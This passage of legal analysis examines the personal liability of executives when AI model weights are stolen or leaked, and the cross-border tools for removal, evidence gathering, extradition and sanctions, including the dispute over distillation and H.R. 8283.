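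According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and his staff then tracked down the hackers, who signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for $100,000 from Uber. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme and didn't mention that the hackers had downloaded anything. Sullivan also approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had taken no data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

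A jury convicted Sullivan of two crimes:

- **Obstructing a federal proceeding** (18 U.S.C. 1505), which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had to show that an agency's proceeding was pending, that he knew about it, and that he corruptly tried to impede it.
- **Misprision of a felony** (18 U.S.C. 4), which carries up to three years. This means knowing that someone has committed a felony, concealing it and failing to report it.

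Joe Sullivan was sentenced to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The appeals court upheld his convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List*.

Neither conviction was for poor security, and both crimes have limits that matter after a model leak. Section 1505 applies only if a federal agency or Congress has already begun a proceeding, so it doesn't cover misleading a state attorney general, though that may break state law. Section 1519 covers some of what section 1505 misses. It carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation, including one that hasn't started yet.

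An executive can be guilty of misprision only if someone else committed a felony and the executive did something to conceal it, so silence alone isn't enough. An outsider who hacks into a developer and takes its weights commits a felony, but an employee who publishes them by mistake doesn't.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether that mattered, because Uber did have a duty and the jury must have found that he caused Uber to break it. An executive whose company has no duty to report would have a better defence. Many developers are in that position under SB 53, which doesn't require them to report a theft that has injured nobody.

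The court also rejected his claim that the agreement made the hack lawful after the fact. It held that permission is judged at the time of access, and warned that otherwise hackers could steal data and then demand retroactive permission along with a ransom. A developer therefore can't make a theft lawful by later paying the thief as a security researcher. The court left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance, which is roughly what Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about.

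Sullivan's *Petition* (2026) to the Supreme Court pointed out that federal appeals courts differ on what judges must tell jurors in section 1505 cases. The Second and Seventh Circuits require the judge to say that jurors must find a link between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. The Ninth Circuit thinks the ordinary instructions already imply this requirement. The difference would rarely help an executive who lied directly to the agency.

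### Misleading investors: SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud in October 2023. Brown had warned colleagues that the company's most important assets were very vulnerable, while its website described strong security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the website go ahead, including those against Brown.

In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. In November the SEC dropped the case instead, and SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the dismissal is permanent, and that the decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

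Brown therefore paid no penalty, but he spent two years as a defendant. The ruling on the website claims remains a warning, though other judges don't have to follow it. A security chief who tells colleagues that anyone on the research staff can copy the weights should not approve a public statement that access is tightly restricted.

### A personal order: Drizly

The FTC can obtain an order against an executive personally without proving a crime. One example is its case against the online alcohol seller Drizly and Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas. In 2018 an employee posted the company's cloud login details on GitHub, and hackers used its servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two years later, another hacker took the personal information of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly and Rellas had known about the security problems since the first incident. It also alleged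 that Drizly didn't require two-factor authentication for GitHub and had no senior executive in charge of security. CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable* reported that the FTC blamed Rellas in its complaint for failing to delegate the job or hire someone to do it.

The FTC's final order of January 2023 didn't fine Rellas, but it requires him to set up a security programme at any future company that collects information from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. These restrictions last ten years (Chakravarty and Zambrano, 2023, *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order Holding Drizly, LLC and Its CEO Accountable*). When the FTC announced the case, each violation could cost up to $46,517. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming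 Rellas.

The FTC could write a similar order for an AI executive, triggered by control of a restricted model instead of customer records. It would first need a valid claim, and as in a case against the company, the difficulty would be showing that poor protection of the weights injured or deceived consumers.

### Why the responsible corporate officer doctrine doesn't reach weights

American food and drug law comes closest to punishing executives for failing to prevent a violation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays recount in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* that the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in 1943. Under the statute, he could be convicted without knowing that anything was wrong. The majority accepted that this was harsh on an innocent person, but thought it justified when that person had responsibility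 for a danger to the public.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule more fully in *US v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to other people. After the Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter, he spoke to the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore division's vice president was investigating and would correct the problem. A second inspection still found rats. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld the conviction because a jury could find that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and had failed to do so. He would have had a defence if he had been powerless to do either.

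Prosecutors have rarely sought prison under this doctrine, according to Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017). In one exception, a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, two egg company executives, to three months in prison each after the company's eggs spread salmonella. The appeals court that upheld the sentences in 2016 pointed to evidence that the DeCosters should have known about the conditions on their farms, so Corporate Compliance Insights is a bit generous in describing the sentences as punishment for something the company did without their knowledge.

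Dotterweich and Park were responsible for something that a statute already made a crime. No federal statute makes it a crime for a company to let someone steal its weights, so there is no offence for which its officers could be responsible. This is true even though a developer's chief executive resembles Park in some ways, especially if auditors have sent warnings.

Courts are unlikely to stretch an existing law to fill this gap. *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives* (2014) explains that the Supreme Court has repeatedly called crimes without intent "disfavored" and looks for some sign that Congress meant to create one. Congress would have to define the minimum security for a dangerous model, make falling below it an offence, and decide what an executive must have known. It could also explicitly make officers liable. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water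 Act both define a "person" who can commit their crimes to include "any responsible corporate officer", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Most environmental crimes still require proof of the defendant's state of mind, which would be a sensible limit for model security crimes too.

### Gross negligence with defence secrets

Section 793(f) of the Espionage Act creates two crimes for anyone entrusted with information "relating to the national defense". The first is letting the information be removed, lost or stolen through gross negligence, which is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. The second is failing to report such a loss promptly to a superior after learning of it. Each carries a maximum of ten years in prison, and neither requires any wish to help a foreign country.

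Weights could be "information" under this section, but they would also have to relate to the national defence. The clearest case is a model that a developer trained on classified documents for the military, particularly if it could repeat their contents. If the developer's head of infrastructure left an unencrypted copy on an office server that everyone could access, prosecutors would have a plausible charge.

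A commercial model that is very good at hacking is a much harder case. The Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), and the statute doesn't mention classification. But later courts have asked whether the government kept the information closely held, and a private company's weights are usually the company's secret, not the government's. Under the main executive order on classification, from 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls, produced or had produced for it. If the government merely uses an ordinary commercial model under a contract, that probably isn't enough to let officials classify the weights.

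An executive also needs fair warning. If the government wants section 793(f) to cover a particular set of weights, it should say so in writing, agree with the company on how to store them, and name the people responsible for them. Otherwise, a jury might doubt that anyone was grossly negligent with defence information they didn't know they had.

Prosecutors hardly ever use the provision. In 2016 FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he knew of only one prosecution for gross negligence in 99 years. He was explaining why the FBI had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton over classified emails on a private server.

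### Directors in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors can owe the company damages if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders normally bring the claim on the company's behalf.

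These claims usually fail, but courts have become more willing to let them continue when the risk is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety before an outbreak killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid.

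Cybersecurity cases have gone worse for shareholders. In 2021, Marriott's directors defeated a claim over a breach that exposed up to 500 million guests' records. SolarWinds' shareholders alleged that its board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. A judge dismissed that case in 2022, reasoning that the board had supervised the risk poorly but not in bad faith. He also said the directors had not let the company break the law, and doubted that failing to guard against other people's crimes was enough to make them liable.

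SB 53 could make a claim against directors over leaked weights stronger than those two. If directors learned that the company was breaking its own published security framework and did nothing, they would be knowingly letting it break the law. A vague framework protects directors as well as the company, because it contains fewer specific commitments that the company could break.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas. A security chief who consciously ignores a serious warning, or hides it from the board, could therefore be sued even if the directors did nothing wrong.

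### Managers under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for important industries, gives senior managers duties of their own. Under Article 20, a company's management body must approve and oversee its security measures and take training, and its members can be held liable for the company's failures. For the most important category of companies, authorities must be able to seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who has not fixed serious problems by a deadline. The ban ends when the company complies.

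The directive lets each country choose the form of liability. Germany's law makes managers who break these duties liable to their company for its losses, which resembles the Delaware approach more than a public fine.

It isn't clear how many AI developers NIS2 covers. The industries listed in the directive include cloud computing but not AI model development. A company that serves models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. Because NIS2 protects networks and services, a regulator would also have to explain why a file theft that interrupted no service showed a breach of the directive. It could reasonably answer that the weak access controls that allowed the theft also put the service at risk.

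### Executives of a host

A host's executives are unlikely to be charged or fined if they remove leaked weights once someone proves that the files are stolen. American prosecutors would generally have to show that an executive knowingly took part in a crime or helped someone commit one.

France has pursued Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, more aggressively. Police arrested him at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Fortune's *Stakes are high for billionaire Pavel Durov as he discovers his fate* (2024) reported that investigators suspected him of 12 offences linked to a failure to curb illegal content. The most serious, complicity in running a platform that let an organised group carry out illegal transactions, carries up to ten years in prison. Judges placed him under formal investigation, which precedes any decision to hold a trial.

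He denies the accusations. In July 2025 the judges let him spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Telegram founder quizzed in France over alleged illegal content on app*. French officials also said Telegram had cooperated better since his arrest. The pressure may therefore have improved cooperation without a conviction, which will encourage other prosecutors and should worry anyone who cares about due process.

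The case was still unresolved in the summer of 2026. Govorit Moskva's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде* relayed an AFP report that he had answered questions for more than six hours in his fourth interview. His lawyers said that two years of investigation had produced no evidence against him, and that they had filed complaints with French and European courts. On 31 July another of his lawyers declined to discuss the continuing investigation, according to RIA Novosti's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026). No trial appears to have begun by early December. (Russia put Durov on an international wanted list that July, as Euronews' *La Russie émet un avis de recherche international* (2026) reported, but that is a separate case.)

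Hugging Face's founders are French and the company has an office in Paris, so French prosecutors could reach its managers more easily than those of most other platforms. A platform operator commits the offence in Durov's case only by knowingly allowing plainly illegal transactions. Hosting one leaked model before anyone complains wouldn't meet that test, but ignoring repeated police requests about a group selling stolen models might.

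### Proposals for personal liability

No proposal to make AI executives personally liable for losing weights appears to have become law, or come close, by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would penalise companies. Lawmakers who wanted to go further could borrow from three older designs:

- **Personal certification.** Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify its financial reports, and a wilfully false certificate carries up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ron Wyden proposed something similar for privacy in 2019. An AI law could make the chief executive certify each year that the company follows its security plan.
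- **Criminal negligence.** A 2019 bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren would have allowed up to a year in prison for executives whose negligence let a company with more than $1 billion in revenue break certain laws. It covered some large violations involving personal data.
- **Named managers.** British banks must assign each major responsibility to a senior manager. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

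The main argument for personal liability is that company fines fall on shareholders and may cost the executive who postponed the security work nothing. Companies and insurers can often cover an executive's legal bills and damages, but the executive has to serve a ban or prison sentence personally.

During the SolarWinds case, industry leaders feared that personal liability would discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses in writing, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. An AI developer whose staff stopped recording weaknesses would be easier to steal from. Security chiefs also often lack the budget or authority to fix the problems they find, so a badly designed law would punish the person who reported them. Since no leading developer can reliably keep out skilled state hackers, punishing an executive for every theft would partly mean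 punishing them for bad luck.

These objections are strong against criminal liability for negligence but much weaker against the British design. A named manager who warned the board and asked for money has taken reasonable steps. A chief executive who refused the request should be held responsible instead, much as the FTC blamed Rellas for leaving nobody in charge of security at Drizly. Prison makes more sense for lying, concealment and perhaps knowingly breaking a clear security rule. The law should also provide that an honest internal record of a weakness can't by itself prove a violation.

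### A worked case

Suppose a large Californian developer has promised in its SB 53 framework that two people will approve every copy of its weights. In March an outside auditor tells the chief operating officer that contractors can copy the weights on their own. The executive does nothing, and when the auditor repeats the warning in June, replies that the fix can wait until after a product launch. On 1 September a contractor copies the weights and sells them to a small private group online. The company finds out the same day, but the executive delays its report to the authorities until 1 October. By then the group has posted the files publicly, though nobody has been hurt.

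Ignoring the two warnings is not a crime. California can seek up to $1 million from the company for breaking its own framework, but nothing from the executive. The FTC might pursue an order like the one against Rellas if customers had relied on the company's promise. Shareholders have a decent claim against the executive, because the June reply shows a conscious choice to leave the company in breach. They could also sue the directors, but only if the warnings reached the board or the board had no system for hearing about them.

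The contractor's theft is a crime. If the weights contained classified defence information, the executive could also be charged under section 793(f), and the two written warnings would be good evidence of gross negligence. Under a new statute modelled on food law, the executive would probably be guilty even if the weights contained no classified information, because the executive had the power to fix the problem and six months to do it.

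California's SB 53 sets no deadline for reporting the theft because nobody was hurt. If the company had signed the EU's code, it would have missed the code's five-day limit, but the company would be responsible for that, not the executive. If someone had died, the company would also have missed SB 53's 15-day deadline, but the executive still wouldn't owe the penalty.

The delay probably did more damage than anything except the theft, because only a small group had the files on 1 September and investigators might have found them. But the executive's criminal risk depends almost entirely on what else happened that month. The table applies to weights that were not classified.

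| What the executive did in September | Likely personal consequence |
|---|---|
| Waited for an internal investigation and told no lies | Probably no crime; a possible shareholder suit |
| Paid the contractor to sign a false statement that the copying was authorised research | Misprision of a felony: up to 3 years |
| Told the FTC, which was already investigating, that no weights had left the company | Obstruction and making a false statement: up to 5 years each |
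| Deleted the audit reports to hinder an expected federal investigation | Destroying records: up to 20 years |
| Raised money from investors while deliberately hiding the theft | SEC penalties and a possible ban from running a public company; prison if prosecutors prove criminal fraud |

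## Enforcing removal and prosecution across borders

Courts and police have power mainly in their own countries, while the people who spread a leak can be anywhere. Suppose a French citizen living in Lyon breaks into a Californian developer's servers, copies the weights of a restricted model, and uploads them to a small hosting company in Toronto with no American office. Someone in Shenzhen downloads the files and reposts them on a Chinese model site. By the next morning, other people are sharing them as a torrent.

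### The host in Toronto

The developer would probably start with a takedown notice under section 512, but that is American law. Canada has a weaker system called "notice and notice". A host that receives a copyright notice must forward it to the uploader and keep records identifying that person for six months. It doesn't have to remove anything, and it normally keeps its protection from copyright liability until it knows that a court has found the uploader's copy infringing. Many Canadian hosts would still delete stolen files if asked, since their own terms allow it.

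If the host refuses, the developer could sue it in California, but the court must have jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. It isn't enough that Americans can visit the host's website. In *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to hear a copyright case against the Polish operator of a video site. Almost a fifth of the site's visitors were American, but the court found that he hadn't aimed it at the United States. Two years later, in *Lang Van v. VNG*, the same court allowed a case against a Vietnamese company that had offered its music app in American app stores. The Toronto host's position would depend on factors such as whether it advertised to Americans or sold them subscriptions.

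Even if the developer won, a Canadian court would have to enforce the order in Canada. In *Pro Swing v. Elta Golf* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Canadian courts can enforce foreign orders to do something, not just orders to pay money. But it refused to enforce the Ohio order in that case, partly because it was unclear whether the order applied outside the United States. No treaty provides for enforcement either. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 excludes intellectual property, and the United States has signed but does not appear to have ratified it.

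The developer would therefore do better to sue in Toronto, where a judge can order the host to remove the files and identify the uploader. This costs more than sending a letter, but an Ontario order takes effect in Ontario without anyone else's approval.

### Worldwide orders after *Equustek*

The best-known worldwide removal order also came from a trade secrets dispute. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's products and using its confidential designs to make a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from its Canadian search site, but Datalink moved its material to new pages. Equustek then asked for an order covering Google's search results worldwide.

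In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority accepted that Google had done nothing wrong, but thought that Datalink couldn't continue its business without appearing in search results. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have achieved little. The court said Google could ask for the order to be changed if it showed that complying would break another country's law.

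Google challenged the Canadian order in a federal court in California. In November 2017, Judge Edward Davila ruled that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States because it treated Google as the publisher of someone else's material, which Section 230 forbids. Equustek didn't defend the case. The following year, a judge in British Columbia refused to cancel the order. American law allowed Google to remove Datalink's pages, though it didn't require this.

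Google therefore still had to obey the order or risk punishment in Canada, where it has staff and revenue. An order like this is useful against any company with something to lose in the country that issues it, but it would have no effect on a search engine with no business in Canada.

Some judges are also reluctant to claim such wide powers. In 2024 an Australian judge refused to make the social network X hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. X had already blocked it in Australia, and the judge expected other countries to ignore or resent a broader order. A worldwide order is easier to justify for model weights because almost every country prohibits the theft of trade secrets, whereas countries disagree about which videos people may watch.

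### Collecting evidence abroad

Prosecutors need the Toronto host's logs to prove who uploaded the files. The traditional way to get them is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under a treaty. The FBI drafts a request, the US Justice Department sends it to its Canadian counterpart, and a Canadian court orders the host to hand over the records, which are sent back through the same channels. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests sent to the United States took about 10 months on average, and many hosts delete logs sooner than that.

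The CLOUD Act of 2018 is faster but covers fewer companies. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. An American warrant could therefore cover files that GitHub keeps in Ireland. The Act also allows agreements that let a foreign country's police send orders directly to American companies, and let American police send orders directly to companies in that country. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Canada does not appear to have one in force.

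| Route | What it offers | Speed | Limit in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence collected by the other country's authorities | Often many months | The host may delete its logs first |
| CLOUD Act | Data controlled by providers under US jurisdiction | Days or weeks | The Toronto host is probably outside US jurisdiction |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Preservation of data for at least 60 days while a formal request follows, and contact points open day and night | Hours or days | China and Russia have not joined |
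| EU production order | Data held by a provider that offers services in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Only authorities in participating EU countries can issue one |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Help with electronic evidence for crimes that carry at least four years in prison | Unknown | Does not appear to be in force |

The FBI should use the Budapest Convention first, since Canada and France both belong to it. Preservation under the convention stops the host from deleting its logs, but it doesn't give investigators access to them.

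French prosecutors may get the logs sooner than American ones. EU production orders have been available since August 2026, and foreign providers that serve EU customers must appoint a representative in the EU to receive them. If the Toronto host has French customers, a prosecutor in Lyon could demand the uploader's details within ten days, although the host could object that Canadian law forbids disclosure. The developer should therefore report the theft in France as well as to the FBI.

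The UN convention could eventually help with countries outside the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and has more than 70 signatories, including China, Russia and the EU. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have reached that number by early December 2026. Human rights groups and technology companies object that it could help repressive governments collect evidence against critics. Even after it takes effect, a government that approves of a theft can easily find grounds to refuse help.

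None of these routes removes a file. They give evidence to police and prosecutors, and the developer can't use them for its own lawsuit.

### Extradition

Extradition is the formal transfer of a suspect to another country for trial. Most treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. Hacking easily meets this requirement, but a charge of trade secret theft alone may not, because some countries, including Britain, have no general crime of that kind. American prosecutors seeking extradition should therefore include a hacking charge if the evidence supports one.

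France doesn't extradite its own citizens to the United States, so the hacker in Lyon probably won't face an American jury unless they leave France. But France can prosecute them under its own law. Fraudulently extracting or transmitting data from a computer system carries up to five years in prison there, the same maximum as the basic American hacking offence.

China and Russia also refuse to extradite their citizens, and neither has an extradition treaty with the United States. Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU countries and international courts. A suspect in any of these countries can still face an American trial if they travel to a country that will extradite them. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine secrets, was arrested in Belgium in 2018 and extradited to the United States six months later. An American judge sentenced him to 20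 years in prison in 2022, but he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

Extradition can take less than three months or more than twelve years. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old with American and Estonian citizenship whom prosecutors accuse of belonging to the hacking group Scattered Spider. Finland detained him in April 2026 and sent him to the United States in late June. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, in January 2012, but the country's justice minister didn't sign his extradition order until August 2024, and he then challenged the order too.

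### Torrents and content-addressed networks

Legal action against the Toronto host does not affect the torrent. A torrent link contains a fingerprint of the files rather than the address of a server. The user's program searches a directory, which can be spread across thousands of users' computers, for people who have files with that fingerprint. The program then downloads pieces from different people and checks each piece against its own fingerprint.

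Content-addressed networks such as IPFS work similarly. On the ordinary web, an address gives a file's location, so removing the file breaks the link. An IPFS address is calculated from the file's contents, so it keeps working as long as anyone on the network offers an identical copy. People without IPFS software can fetch files through gateways, which are ordinary websites connected to the network. A gateway's operator can block an address after a complaint, but users can switch to another gateway or install the software.

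A judge can order one person to stop sharing a torrent, but that leaves everyone else's copies in place. Legal action against the site that lists the torrents is not much more effective. Swedish courts convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay in 2009, and police seized its servers in 2014, but the site came back within weeks.

People who share files by torrent reveal their internet addresses to everyone they exchange pieces with, so the developer's investigators can join the network and record who is offering the files. The investigators should not upload any pieces themselves. The developer can then ask a court to identify the most active users. These users may be in dozens of countries and may have hidden their addresses with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another computer.

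### Site blocking and search delisting

If a site ignores court orders, a judge may be able to order internet providers to block it. Britain and EU countries allow this against pirate sites. The United States has no general site-blocking law, though members of Congress have proposed one.

The economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied what happened after British internet providers blocked 53 pirate sites in November 2014. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, total piracy among the people affected fell by 22%, and visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%. An earlier block of The Pirate Bay alone had much less effect, because users moved to other sites. The film industry helped to fund the researchers' centre, but they still reported the disappointing result for The Pirate Bay, which suggests that the funding didn't decide their findings.

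A 22% fall is much less useful to the developer of a dangerous model than to a film studio, which earns money from each person who gives up piracy and buys a ticket. Of 1,000 people who would have downloaded the weights, 780 still would, probably including the most determined criminals. The British users also had lawful alternatives, whereas a developer that restricts its model offers most people none.

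Blocking would also be far too broad if the leaked files were on a large host. Connections are encrypted, so internet providers can usually see which site someone visits but not which page. To block one repository, they would have to block all of Hugging Face or GitHub. India briefly blocked GitHub in December 2014 over a small number of posts supporting the Islamic State, and cut off its own programmers.

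Delisting, which removes a page from search results, avoids that damage but leaves the page online. Google said in 2016 that it sent almost 90% fewer visitors to pirate sites after pushing them down in its results. That figure doesn't include visitors from forums, such as the one where LLaMA spread. Delisting is still worth requesting in the first few days because it costs little and makes the files harder for casual users to find.

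### Chinese hosts and courts

The copy on the Chinese site needs a separate response. China has its own large model hosts, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. A developer that waits for an American judgment probably won't be able to enforce it in China. Chinese courts have enforced some American money judgments, beginning with one in Wuhan in 2017. At the end of 2021, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made foreign judgments easier to enforce, but it excluded intellectual property and unfair competition cases.

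A foreign developer can seek removal of leaked weights under Chinese law. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, someone whose rights a user has infringed can send the host a notice with preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. The host must promptly forward the notice and take necessary measures, or share liability for any further harm. American law has no equivalent notice procedure for trade secrets, but the Civil Code lists them among intellectual property rights, so a developer can use Article 1195 without claiming copyright in the weights.

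The uploader can reply with a statement that they did nothing wrong. The host then lifts its measures unless the developer files a complaint or sues within a reasonable time. A developer that sends a mistaken notice can be liable for any resulting damage.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects trade secrets, using roughly the same tests as American law for what counts as a secret and who is liable when someone steals one. Courts can multiply damages by up to five for serious and malicious infringement. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court awarded the carmaker Geely about 640 million yuan (roughly $90 million) against a rival that had hired dozens of Geely's staff and used its technology.

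In urgent cases, Chinese courts must decide within 48 hours whether to grant an injunction, and the Supreme People's Court counts the imminent disclosure of a trade secret as urgent. The American drug company Eli Lilly got an injunction from a Shanghai court in 2013 after an employee downloaded confidential files and refused to let the company check that he had deleted them. A developer would need a Chinese lawyer, authenticated company documents and probably money as security. It would also help to have a Chinese notary record the web page, since courts there give notarised evidence great weight.

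The Shenzhen user may be easier to identify than an American uploader because Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities. But the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The developer therefore needs a Chinese court or the Chinese police to obtain the user's name. Chinese prosecutors can also prosecute trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison.

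A case in China has its own risks. The court may appoint an expert to compare the suspect files with the original, and a developer won't want to hand over its weights. It can offer hashes and ask for a closed hearing, but proving that a fine-tuned copy came from the original might require more evidence. The secret may also be public by then. It is also hard to predict how a judge in a politically sensitive case would treat an American company, especially one that refuses to serve Chinese customers.

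The Chinese government might want the model removed for its own reasons. In July 2026 Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of China's open-weight models, and doubted that it would let easily misused hacking models stay online for long. If officials choose to act, they can have a Chinese site take down a file faster than any court could.

American courts have more influence over a Chinese company that does business in the United States than over a hobbyist in Shenzhen who has no American sales to lose. Hytera, a Shenzhen radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen source code, started a competing case in Shenzhen against the wishes of a court in Chicago. In April 2024 the Chicago judge fined Hytera $1 million a day and ordered it to stop selling radios worldwide. Hytera soon withdrew the Shenzhen case, and an appeals court suspended the penalties.

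### Sanctions and the dispute over distillation

When courts can't reach a foreign company, the US government can restrict its trade or freeze its assets. In 2026, most of the debate about using these powers against Chinese AI companies was about distillation (training one model on another's answers) rather than leaked files.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, he said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, but he didn't explain how the government knew. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table".

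CyberScoop also reported Anthropic's earlier accusation that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks. Each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. A company can therefore detect distillation only by linking many accounts that look ordinary on their own, whereas a single matching hash is strong evidence that someone has copied a file.

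In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in their warning about distillation, and said the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that they lacked evidence and a legal basis. It pointed to the very short time between the release of the American models and the Chinese ones. It also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests. The ministry repeated its objections in September and threatened "resolute countermeasures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

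The argument about timing has some merit. The Commerce Department's June order had kept Fable offline for more than two weeks, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Uren recounts that Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would gain from a crackdown, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. But a company can use a rival's answers late in training, so a short gap doesn't rule out distillation. The argument that everyone distils is also a weak defence if Moonshot used false accounts to get around a ban.

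China's threats are believable. On 22 June it announced restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) calls this a likely response to the Pentagon adding Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies.

### H.R. 8283

On 15 April 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on distillation, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, it would give officials 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" or sell the fraudulent accounts used in them. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of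 foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also block offenders' property in the United States.

The bill defines an extraction attack as querying a closed model to take its capabilities without permission and use them to build or improve another model, if the querying gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid it. Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the number of queries, coordination between accounts and the timing of the rival model's development.

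Because the definition depends on "querying" a model, neither the hacker in Lyon, who copied files, nor the person in Shenzhen, who downloaded them, seems to have carried out an extraction attack, even though the bill's title mentions theft and its introduction refers to the acquisition of weights. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as covering foreign entities that illicitly access a model's "technical characteristics" to replicate or improve a model. That could include stolen weights, depending on the exact definition. Congress could remove the doubt by mentioning copied files explicitly.

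Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but argues that sanctions shouldn't depend on private terms of service, which companies can change whenever they like. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, because the names would probably come from AI companies with an interest in the result. Both changes seem sensible. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot shows how little evidence the public might see without such a summary.

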